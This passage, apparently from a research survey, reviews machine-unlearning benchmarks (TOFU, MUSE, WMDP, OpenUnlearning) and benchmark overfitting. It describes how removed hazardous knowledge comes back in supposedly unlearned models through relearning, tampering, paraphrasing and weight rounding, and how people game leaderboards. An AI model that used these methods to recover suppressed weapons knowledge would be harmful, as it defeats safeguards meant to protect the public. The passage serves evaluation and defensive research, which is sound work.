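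$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUROC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUROC}(\text{retrained})}$$

A large negative value means the model still recognises the texts. A large positive value means the method went too far, leaving the model so unusually bad at these texts that an attacker can tell something happened to them.

The other three criteria are for the company running the model. The model should still answer questions about the retain set, and unlearning should still work with larger forget sets and with several unlearning requests in a row.

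Lee and colleagues ran eight methods. Two are gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler version that limits how far the model can move from the original. Each also appears with two kinds of protection for the retain set, which makes six. The seventh, task vectors, overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. The eighth, Who's Harry Potter, uses a similar copy to adjust the predictions while the model writes. These are some of the results on news, all in per cent:

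| Model | Word-for-word memory | Questions on the forget set | PrivLeak | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO, with predictions on the retain set held steady | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
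| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The retrained reference model scored 33.1 on questions about articles it wasn't trained on, partly because ROUGE gives credit for overlapping words. Perfect unlearning would therefore match that score, and a score of 0 indicates damage to the model. Gradient ascent got the best privacy score in the table, but the resulting model couldn't answer anything.

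The gradient ascent and NPO baselines might have done better with a different stopping rule. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the model answered retain-set questions worse than the retrained reference. On the books data, the original model scored 66.9 on these questions and the reference 74.5, so the model was below the limit before unlearning began, and the rule would have ended most of those runs after one epoch. On the news data, the original model started only 0.2 points above the limit.

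With larger forget sets and repeated requests, utility fell further. Lee and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested weren't ready for real use.

### WMDP and representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests real knowledge with expert-written four-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The paper reports 4,157 questions but OpenUnlearning lists 3,668, so authors should say which release they used.

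The aim is to lower accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the score for guessing, without lowering scores on other tests. Li and colleagues compared their own method, CUT, with three earlier ones on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench measures the quality of conversation:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Biology questions | Cyber questions |
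|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before unlearning | 58.5 | 7.33 | 65.5 | 42.9 |
| CUT | 57.0 | 7.20 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| SCRUB | 53.7 | 7.09 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| SSD | 41.5 | 5.48 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| LLMU | 45.2 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 38.2 |

CUT greatly lowered accuracy on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, which test ordinary knowledge that students need. This damage is hard to see in the average MMLU score.

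Later papers use a relative of CUT called RMU. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trace it to the same work and give its loss, which in simplified form is

$$\|\phi(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \|\phi(x_r) - \phi_0(x_r)\|^2$$

$\phi$ gives the activations of the edited model at one layer, and $\phi_0$ gives those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text $x_f$ towards a random vector $u$ with strength $c$. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text $x_r$ close to those of the original model. CUT works similarly, but it pushes in the direction given by the activation for the prompt "You are a novice at" a topic minus the activation for "You are an expert at" the same topic.

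WMDP has no comparison model trained without the data to be unlearned, because Zephyr learned its biology in pretraining and nobody is going to pretrain it again without those texts. WMDP therefore lacks TOFU's main advantage, but it tests knowledge that models acquired in the normal way. In TOFU and MUSE, the knowledge is added in a short fine-tuning run just before unlearning, which Maini and colleagues list among TOFU's limitations. A method that can undo a recent fine-tuning run may do worse on knowledge the model learned from thousands of documents.

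### Why a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone

An unlearned model can fail a test without having lost the knowledge. Preference optimisation trains a model to say that it doesn't know, and this behaviour can change. With CUT and RMU, researchers usually update only three layers, so whatever the other layers store is still there. The edit may only stop later layers from using it.

Small changes to the test or the model can also bring answers back. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models up to tenfold. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who rounded an unlearned model's weights to lower precision, a common way to save memory. The model's PrivLeak score indicated successful unlearning before the rounding but not after. Because rounding can't add knowledge to a model, this is unusually clear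 evidence that the unlearned information was still there.

Because accuracy alone wasn't enough, Li and colleagues ran two further tests. They trained linear probes on half the questions to pick the right answer from the activations of models edited with CUT, then tested the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract the answer to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

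Neither result is much evidence about fine-tuning, because a linear probe finds only information linearly available at the layer it reads, and two questions are too few for a general claim about robustness. Li and colleagues list harmful fine-tuning through a company's interface among the threats unlearning should address, so relearning is relevant to their use case. It matters even more for models whose weights anyone can download.

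### A relearning test, worked through

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions about some topic. After unlearning it answers 30%, and after a short fine-tuning run 62%. The usual summary is the share of the loss that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{62 - 30}{70 - 30} = \frac{32}{40} = 80\%$$

This looks like proof that the unlearning was superficial, but the fine-tuning run may have taught the model the answers. If the relearning data contain the forgotten facts, any model will improve on them, including one that never knew them. So a model that never saw the data must get the same relearning dose, meaning the same texts, in the same amount, with the same training settings. Here are two ways that the comparison could turn out:

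| Model | Before the dose | After the dose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Never saw the data, first case | 30% | 58% | 28 points |
| Never saw the data, second case | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

Recovery is 80% in both cases. In the first, the relearning dose alone accounts for nearly all of it, and the unlearned model scores only 4 points higher than a model that never learned the material. With 400 test questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the advantage could be noise. In the second, the same dose gives a model that never learned the material almost no gain, so 28 of the 32 points must come from something the unlearning left behind.

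Dorna and colleagues build this comparison into a formula. For a metric $m$, with $a$ marking the value before relearning and $b$ the value after it, they compute

$$r = \frac{m^a_{\text{ret}} - m^b_{\text{ret}}}{m^a_{\text{unl}} - m^b_{\text{unl}}}, \qquad R = \min(r, 1)$$

The numerator is the change in the retain model and the denominator is the change in the unlearned model. In the example, $R$ is 28/32 = 0.875 in the first case and 4/32 = 0.125 in the second. A value of 1 means the unlearned model learned no faster than a model that had never seen the data.

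The formula can mislead when the models start with different scores. Suppose the model that never saw the data scores 40%, because some questions are guessable, and the dose raises its score to 45%. The unlearned model starts 10 points lower, at 30%, so its first 10 points of improvement may only repair damage from the unlearning. The final scores are more informative here. The unlearned model finishes 17 points ahead, which is a large gap but much smaller than the 80% recovery suggests.

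The two models look alike after a very small relearning dose, because neither has changed much, and after a very large one, because both have learned the material. Plotting accuracy against dose for both models avoids having to pick one size. It also makes the test harder to game. If the test used a single known dose, a developer could build a method that withstands that dose but no larger one, much as developers can tailor methods to the fixed attack sets in robustness leaderboards.

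WMDP has no comparison model trained without the data, so researchers can use relearning texts that don't contain the answers. If the model's accuracy still returns, the texts can't have supplied the answers, provided researchers have checked that the texts don't help with the questions.

### What the relearning studies found

Relearning became a recognised problem in 2024. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues tested it on TOFU, on WMDP and on models that had unlearned Harry Potter, with baselines from gradient ascent to RMU. They found, among other things, that fine-tuning on text about a novel's characters could reactivate passages that the model had supposedly forgotten. They also checked the relearning texts separately and reported that they are uninformative by themselves, which makes such a result convincing.

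Researchers call this benign relearning, because the new training data don't contain the forgotten content. A model that had truly lost the content should not recover it this way. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) also reported relearning.

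*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) studies attacks that change the model itself, such as fine-tuning, and reports that they can easily undo even defences designed to withstand them. Researchers can use the 64 models released with the paper to study the difference between weak and robust removal. The models are also useful as baselines, since a new method should survive tampering better than existing ones.

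The most recent work, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), finds that the main cause of benign relearning is syntax, the structure of the sentences, and that topic plays only a limited role. Most researchers had assumed that relearning texts work because they are about a related topic. The forgotten material tends to repeat the same sentence patterns, so the paper proposes breaking up these patterns in the forget set before unlearning. It reports that this consistently suppresses benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less harm to the model's other abilities.

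If the paper is right, researchers who choose relearning texts only by topic could miss the most effective ones and conclude that a method is safer than it is. The problem would be especially serious for TOFU, because GPT-4 wrote its questions and answers using one template. Researchers could guard against this by testing with texts that match the forget set in topic only, in form only, in both, and in neither. The last group is a control that shows how much unlearned material returns after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

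### Grading the metrics

Dorna and colleagues used relearning to test whether the metrics themselves are reliable, which earlier suites had neglected to do. Their suite, OpenUnlearning, has nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and more than 450 released models. They tested 12 of the metrics on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the largest TOFU forget set.

They first checked whether each metric could distinguish models that had learned the facts to be forgotten from models that hadn't. They trained 30 of each kind, varying the training settings and the form of the data so that a metric couldn't separate the groups by a superficial difference. A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC for separating the two groups.

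Then they took about 400 unlearned models and fine-tuned them again on the forget set, giving retain models the same treatment. They dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, since nobody would use them, and models that the metric didn't rate as unlearned. $R$ is then a grade for the metric. A low value means that many models the metric had passed regained the knowledge suspiciously fast. These are four of the metrics:

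| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

A slightly modified version of the truth ratio was the best of the 12 metrics at recognising whether a model had ever learned the facts, but among the worst at predicting whether unlearned facts would come back. The second result casts doubt on TOFU's forget quality, which depends on the truth ratio. Both results make sense if unlearning methods can change a model's preference between right and wrong answers without removing whatever produced that preference. Dorna and colleagues rate extraction strength the most reliable metric overall.

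Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that these grades come from one small model and one kind of knowledge. Nearly every metric got a perfect grade on their third stress test, which reads answers from a middle layer, so that test did little to distinguish the metrics.

### Why the ranking of methods is unstable

Before OpenUnlearning, methods were hard to compare across suites. RMU's inventors introduced it only for WMDP, and NPO's formulation differed between TOFU and MUSE. Dorna and colleagues ran eight methods on TOFU with 27 tuning trials each. They scored each method on forgetting, privacy and utility, and took the harmonic mean of the three. The last column below leaves privacy out:

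| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Forgetting and utility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model (never saw the data) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| AltPO, which trains the model on plausible false answers | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
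| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. In the last column, the retain model, which unlearning methods try to match, scores lower than all five methods. This happens because the forgetting score rises as a model does worse on the forgotten questions, so a method that breaks the model on those questions scores higher than the retain model. A better score would measure the distance from the retain model in either direction, as forget quality and PrivLeak do.

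The tuning probably also affected the overall ranking. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because in practice nobody has the retain model that the privacy measures need. This favours settings that make a model forget too much, which the privacy score then penalises. Gradient difference might rank higher with milder settings. Dorna and colleagues warn that the ranking procedure and tuning criterion can change the order a lot.

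None of the columns includes relearning. Dorna and colleagues explain that relearning requires access to the weights and takes computing time, so it belongs in a final audit before deployment rather than in routine scoring. That is a good reason for an outside auditor who can only query a model to skip relearning, but a weak one for researchers who have the weights and have just run a fine-tuning method on them.

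### What critics say about the benchmarks

Thaker, Hu and colleagues call unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in the subtitle of *Position* (2024). They argue that many of these benchmarks share properties that can make a method look like an advance when it isn't one. They attacked particular methods to show this, but say they don't mean to discredit any one method or benchmark.

Dorna and colleagues accept the criticism and apply it to their own framework, which inherits the limits of the suites it contains. They add that dividing the data into a forget set and a retain set may need rethinking. In a real deletion request, somebody first has to find all the relevant data, and no one supplies a list of what to keep. Maini and colleagues had already said that TOFU skips this problem.

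TOFU tests models on the same questions it trains them on, so a method can score well by making a model fail only on those exact wordings. OpenUnlearning closes this loophole by testing on paraphrased questions. Older TOFU scores therefore aren't comparable with new ones, and authors shouldn't copy them as baselines.

Unlearning papers still commonly report accuracy on the forgotten questions as a main result. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, and reports lower accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions with slightly higher MMLU. This shows that its method suppresses answers better than RMU and does less damage to other knowledge, but a test such as relearning would be needed to show that it removes more of the targeted knowledge.

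### Which suites include the attack

| Suite | Main scores | Baselines | A model that never saw the data | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Forget quality; model utility | Gradient ascent; gradient difference; KL minimisation; preference optimisation | Yes | Not part of either score |
| MUSE | Six criteria | Eight methods based on gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter | Yes | Not one of the six |
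| WMDP | Accuracy on hazardous questions; MMLU; MT-Bench | LLMU; SCRUB; SSD | No | Not part of the main scores |
| OpenUnlearning | Forgetting, privacy and utility on TOFU; also runs MUSE and WMDP | Nine methods, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO | Yes, for TOFU | Supplied as an optional stress test; grades the metrics but doesn't rank the methods |

SAEBench's small unlearning test also scores only accuracy.

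Someone with a new unlearning method should probably start with OpenUnlearning, because it already includes the baselines and relearning code. Each baseline should get as many tuning trials as the new method. The results should include the retain model's score on every metric, so readers can see which methods forget too much. The unlearned model, the retain model and the best baseline should then all get the same relearning training, in several amounts, using text with and without the forgotten facts. Dorna and colleagues report that a run with their 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory, so at that scale the relearning runs add hours of work at most.

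## Checking whether a gain is only a fit to the benchmark

A method that beats every baseline on a suite may be better in general, or it may be overfit to the suite, scoring higher only with that benchmark's particular data, models, judge or baselines. Researchers who work on one fixed test for months learn what raises the score, even if they never try to game it.

### How methods come to fit a suite

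The most familiar way to overfit a benchmark is to use its test set repeatedly. A researcher tries twenty versions of a method, scores each one on the test data and publishes the best. Part of that version's lead is luck, and readers don't see the other nineteen. AxBench and SAEBench are vulnerable to this because anyone can run them privately as often as they like. AxBench chooses steering strengths on separate instructions, which protects that choice, but researchers can still change the method after seeing the final scores.

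MIB's private test sets are harder to exploit, although the descriptions of its entry procedure mention no limit on how often a team can submit. The private Mary-and-John sentences use new names, but Mueller and colleagues wrote all the arithmetic questions, public and private, in the same six wordings, so a method that depends on those wordings would not score lower on the private set.

A method can also fit the judge. AxBench's instruction rating doesn't measure how informative an answer is, so tuning on the score can lead a method to produce vague answers that mention the concept, whether or not human readers would prefer them.

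Methods are most likely to overfit to Gemma 2, because all three interpretability suites use it and open SAEs for it already exist. Results on it don't always carry over to other models, as Jørgensen and Hansen found when they tried their method for choosing SAE features on Llama. A group that tests only on Gemma could also abandon a useful idea, such as Delisle and Tan's repair for SAEs, which helped mainly on other models.

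Many of the concepts in AxBench are about particular words, so a method that is good at inserting vocabulary will score higher on AxBench's list than on one made up of tones, intentions or styles of argument.

Finally, a new method may beat only the weakest version of a baseline. On MIB's hard science questions with Llama, a method with a CMD of 0.25 would beat EAP-IG-activations (0.37) but lose to plain EAP (0.18). A paper that listed only EAP-IG-activations, the more sophisticated baseline, would make the method look like an improvement when it isn't.

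### How much of a gain luck can produce

Suppose a method's true interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on MIB's 50 private colour questions is 90%. If each question counts once, the standard error of its measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 points. Now suppose that ten teams enter equally good methods whose errors are independent. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about $1.54 \times 4.2 \approx 6.5$ points better than it is. (An exact calculation gives 6.0, because no score can go above 100%.) The same happens if one team tries ten versions and reports the best.

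In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the methods answer the same questions. If one question is confusing, most methods will get it wrong, and if the 50 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores will rise together without changing the ranking. Only the part of the error that differs between methods can produce a false winner. If every pair of methods has errors with correlation $\rho$, and $\sigma$ is the standard error, the winner's expected advantage falls to

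$$1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The table gives this advantage in points for a true accuracy of 90%. A correlation of 0.8 is illustrative but plausible for ten variants of one method.

| Test items | Standard error | Best of ten, independent errors | Best of ten, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (MIB's colour questions) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 (MIB's city facts) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 (CIFAR-10, an image benchmark) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

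Shared questions also allow a more sensitive comparison between two methods. A paired test looks only at the questions where the methods disagree, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. If the methods are equally good, each should win about half of the disagreements. When a baseline answers 45 of 50 questions correctly, even a perfect method can win only five disagreements. The probability of such a one-sided result by luck is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%, so no method can show a statistically significant improvement over that baseline on this test at the usual 5% threshold.

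This limit is relevant to the shared task on MIB. Arad and colleagues list best-layer scores of 94 for the non-linear featurizer and 91 for DAS on the position variable for the colour questions in Llama. The organisers may have scored more than 50 pairs, since Mueller and colleagues trained on about 300 examples made from 110 questions. But pairs made from one question tend to succeed or fail together, so extra pairs from the same question add less information than pairs from new questions would.

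Reporting the best layer adds a second round of selection. For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at every layer and kept the best position for each. They reported the best layer's score and the average over layers. The inflation from picking the best layer is much smaller than it would be for 32 independent attempts, because neighbouring layers have similar activations (each layer only adds to the residual stream) and most layers score too low to come out best by chance. If five layers near the peak were equally good, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the best would score about 2.2 points too high. The average over layers is safer, though it still includes the choice of position. A cleaner approach is to choose the layer and position on MIB's validation set and report only that combination's test score.

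### What happens when people reuse a test set

In theory, reuse can do enormous damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no model at all. Suppose the hidden answers are a list of yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses and note each one's score.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

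Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not, and voting adds up these small advantages. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Their defence, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly improves on the team's previous best. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If $R_{t-1}$ is the error rate on display and $\hat R_t$ is the new submission's error rate on $n$ items, then

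$$R_t = \begin{cases} \hat R_t & \text{if } \hat R_t < R_{t-1} - s/\sqrt{n} \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the team's best. Suppose that on five of 50 questions, one of the two submissions is right and the other is wrong. If the new one is right on four of those five, it improves by 6 points, which is more than the margin of about 4.4, so the leaderboard shows its score. If it is right on three, it improves by 2 points, which is less than the margin of about 4.5, so the leaderboard keeps the old score. The test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt call their use of it heuristic.

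The Ladder works because failed attempts reveal very little. Blum and Hardt prove that, with $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error of a fixed-margin version is at most proportional to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. Their attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions would multiply the attack's effect by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.4. A team can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

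Real competitors seem to overfit much less than the attack does. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle scored them on 3,600 public items during the contest and on 8,400 private items at the end. Among the top 50 submissions, public scores were slightly worse than private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

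Image classification was a harder test, because researchers had reused the same images for many years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new CIFAR-10 test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10%, but the drop was smaller for newer models, which is evidence against overfitting because those models had the most opportunity to benefit from reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did the same for the larger ImageNet benchmark and found almost exactly the same ranking of models. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The study attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

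Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reached a much more worrying conclusion about Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

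The calculation for MIB also applies here. Singh and colleagues give error margins of about 21 points on each score. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so part of the gain from choosing the best would have been real. Singh and colleagues' simulated estimates are harder to use, because they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

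Access to the Arena's data may matter as much as luck. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on instruction data and raised the share that came from the Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This is direct evidence that training can fit a model to a benchmark's style of question. Most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this interest.

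### Why the evidence disagrees

All the models in the ImageNet study classify the same images, so their errors are strongly correlated and much of the luck cancels when they are compared. That doesn't happen on the Arena, where two models get different prompts and different voters. The Arena also has many models within a few points of each other, while the ImageNet study compared models from nearly a decade of progress. Reusing a benchmark can change the order of the top models without hiding large improvements.

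Kaggle teams also have less incentive to overfit the public leaderboard, because the private scores decide the winner and a team that overfits loses. Companies on the Arena compete on the public score itself, so a company that could withdraw bad results had a strong incentive to try many versions.

The image studies are also only partly reassuring, because the new images came from the same procedure as the old ones. Such a test can detect a fit to particular images but not a fit to the kind of image the procedure produces. The equivalent for a steering suite would be to test on 500 new concepts from Neuronpedia with the same judge and the same Gemma model. A method that exploits the judge would still pass.

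Interpretability suites have few entrants so far, and the shared task drew only ten methods, so years of reuse are probably not the main problem. Small tests, small gains and private tuning on public data are more serious. Even with thousands of test items, a contest's top entries can be hard to separate. Blum and Hardt compared the leading public submission with the next nine on the 8,400 private items, and after they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it.

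A gap between public and private scores can also come from a mistake in the evaluation rather than overfitting. In one preprint of the MIB paper, the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs was nearly the same on both sets, usually within 0.01. But its CPR on the hard science questions with Llama was 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, close to the 0.25 of random circuits. EAP and EAP-IG-activations dropped similarly, to 0.26 and 0.28. These methods have few settings to tune, and their CMD on the same questions hardly changed, so a mistake in the private run is more likely than overfitting.

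### A procedure for checking a gain

An author can run these checks before publishing, and a reviewer can ask for them:

1. Count every version that anyone scored on the test data, including those the team abandoned, and report the number. With ten versions, a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by ten. On a 50-question test, the chosen version would then have to win nine disagreements and lose none, a gain of 18 points.
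2. Train the method with at least three random seeds, as the noise in SAE benchmarks already shows is necessary, and give an interval for the difference from the best baseline. On AxBench, that means resampling whole concepts instead of single answers, because answers about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together.
3. Test on new concepts from a different source, after fixing all the settings. This is cheap, since training examples for another 500 AxBench concepts would cost about $4.
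4. Test on a model from another family that played no part in developing the method. The suite's own tuning rules still apply, so a steering method may choose a new strength for each concept.
5. Score the same answers with a second judge from a different developer, and rate a sample by hand. If the gain appears only under the first judge, the method has probably learned to suit it.
6. Run the strongest baselines through every step, with as many tuning trials as the new method had.

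Running the baselines on new concepts too makes it possible to tell a harder test from overfitting. Suppose a new steering method scores 0.62 on the original concepts and the best baseline scores 0.54. On new concepts, they score 0.50 and 0.48. The lower scores suggest that the new concepts are harder, as with ImageNet's new images. But the gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.02, so about three quarters of the gain didn't carry over. If the new scores had been 0.56 and 0.48, the whole gain would have carried over. The gaps need confidence intervals too, because a small test can make a real gain appear to shrink.

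Jørgensen and Hansen did part of this check when they retested SAEs on AxBench. They kept a layer and some forums out of tuning, which protects well against fitting particular tags. It doesn't protect against fitting the judge, because they adjusted the settings by hand to raise the judge's concept rating and then measured success with the same kind of rating. A second judge would have been useful.

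Organisers can help by making selection visible. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a disclosed number of private versions, such as three at a time. MIB could adopt both rules without changing its tests. It could also apply the Ladder to its accuracy scores, because it already computes the result for each item.

For the colour questions, a larger test would help more than any submission rule. With 1,000 questions instead of 50, the best of ten independent entries would gain 1.5 points from luck instead of 6.5. Mueller and colleagues made only 260 colour questions, so they would first have to find many more objects with an obvious colour.

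## Keeping the baselines up to date

Even a suite that resists overfitting becomes less useful if its baselines stay the same while methods, judges and models change. The simplest case is a frozen baseline, a score copied from an earlier paper. But a rerun baseline can also be out of date if people use an old version of it.

### How a baseline goes stale

Researchers copy baseline scores because rerunning a baseline takes compute and time. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) combines AxBench scores from three earlier papers with its own runs, and marks each copied score with a symbol that gives its source. For prompting on the 9B Gemma at layer 20, the copied score is 1.075. The paper also reran prompting, apparently on the first 100 of the 500 concepts, and got 1.079. The standard deviation was 0.226, so an average over 100 concepts has a standard error of about 0.02, much larger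 than the difference between the two scores. But AxBench's SAE score at layer 31 nearly tripled when Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reran it. Readers can't tell from a table of copied scores which ones a rerun would reproduce, and Jørgensen and Hansen relied on a copied score for LoRA.

Copied scores may also have been calculated differently. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* distinguishes fair scores from oracle scores, which use the steering strength that works best on all the test instructions. Oracle scores will usually be higher, so a baseline with an oracle score looks too strong next to methods with fair scores.

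The judge can change too. AxBench and SAEBench both use GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface on its shutdown date. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, a user quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, about 16 months after its release, and asks which version the general name "gpt-5-mini" will refer to after the dated version closes. Researchers who call a judge by its general name may therefore get a different judge without changing their code.

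Target models go out of date more slowly, but the effect on results can be larger. In AxBench, moving to the larger Gemma model improved prompting far more than it improved the steering methods, so a comparison on small models from 2024 probably understates how well prompting would work on current models.

Prompting may also have improved because a newer model would probably write better prompts than GPT-4o mini did. But prompting's average on the AxBench leaderboard was still 0.894 in April 2026, as in the original paper.

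The best method to compare with may not be in the original suite. RePS, a later steering method from the AxBench group, averages 0.720. A new method that scored 0.65 would beat every one-direction method in the AxBench paper, the best of which scored 0.543, but still score below RePS.

### How a copied score misleads

Suppose an old paper reports a steering score of 0.54 for a baseline, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. A new paper tests its own method with a newer judge, gets 0.65, and reports a gain of 0.11 over the copied 0.54.

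Suppose also that the newer judge is more lenient about answers that hint at the concept without stating it. The old judge rated the concept 0 in these answers, and the new one rates it 1. If such an answer gets 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, its overall score goes from 0 to

$$\frac{3}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}} = 1.5$$

If 10 of every 100 answers are like this, the average rises by 0.15. Suppose that this is true of both methods:

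| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| New method | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The new method is 0.04 worse under either judge. The reported gain of 0.11 is the sum of that difference and the change in the judge:

$$0.65 - 0.54 = (0.65 - 0.69) + (0.69 - 0.54) = -0.04 + 0.15$$

A reader of the new paper sees only the 0.54 and the 0.65, so they can't detect the mistake. Adding 0.15 to every old score wouldn't be a safe correction, because a method that rarely produces borderline answers would gain much less from the lenient judge.

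### Ways of maintaining a suite

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a leaderboard for image classifiers that should keep working when someone deliberately alters the images. They designed it partly in response to the weaknesses of earlier attempts, which had tried most of the options open to a maintainer:

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
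|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen release | Two contests on robust classifiers, in 2017 and 2018, that closed on a deadline | Every score stays comparable | The results cover only the best methods at the time |
| Versioned releases | SAEBench | Maintainers can correct mistakes without erasing old results | Readers may cite the wrong version |
| Organisers rerun every entry | RobustBench; MIB, for new entries | All entries face the same conditions | Somebody has to supply staff and compute |
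| Community contributions | AxBench; RobustML, a collection of claims about robust classifiers | Costs the organisers little | Contributions may not come |

RobustML ran no standard attack of its own and relied on outsiders to test the claims it collected. Croce and colleagues write that outsiders tested them too rarely, and that RobustML no longer gave a full picture of the field.

The interpretability and unlearning suites use a mixture of these approaches. Here are their most recent dated records, with RobustBench for comparison:

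| Suite | Latest dated record | Size | Who scores a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Leaderboard with a 2026 method, April 2026 | 12 steering rows; 12 detection rows | Its authors, who then ask to add a row |
| SAEBench | Version 1.0, March 2025 | More than 200 SAEs | Anyone, with the released code |
| MIB | Report on the shared task, November 2025 | Ten new methods from four teams | The organisers, on private data |
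| OpenUnlearning | Paper, 2025 | Nine methods; more than 450 models | Anyone, with the released code |
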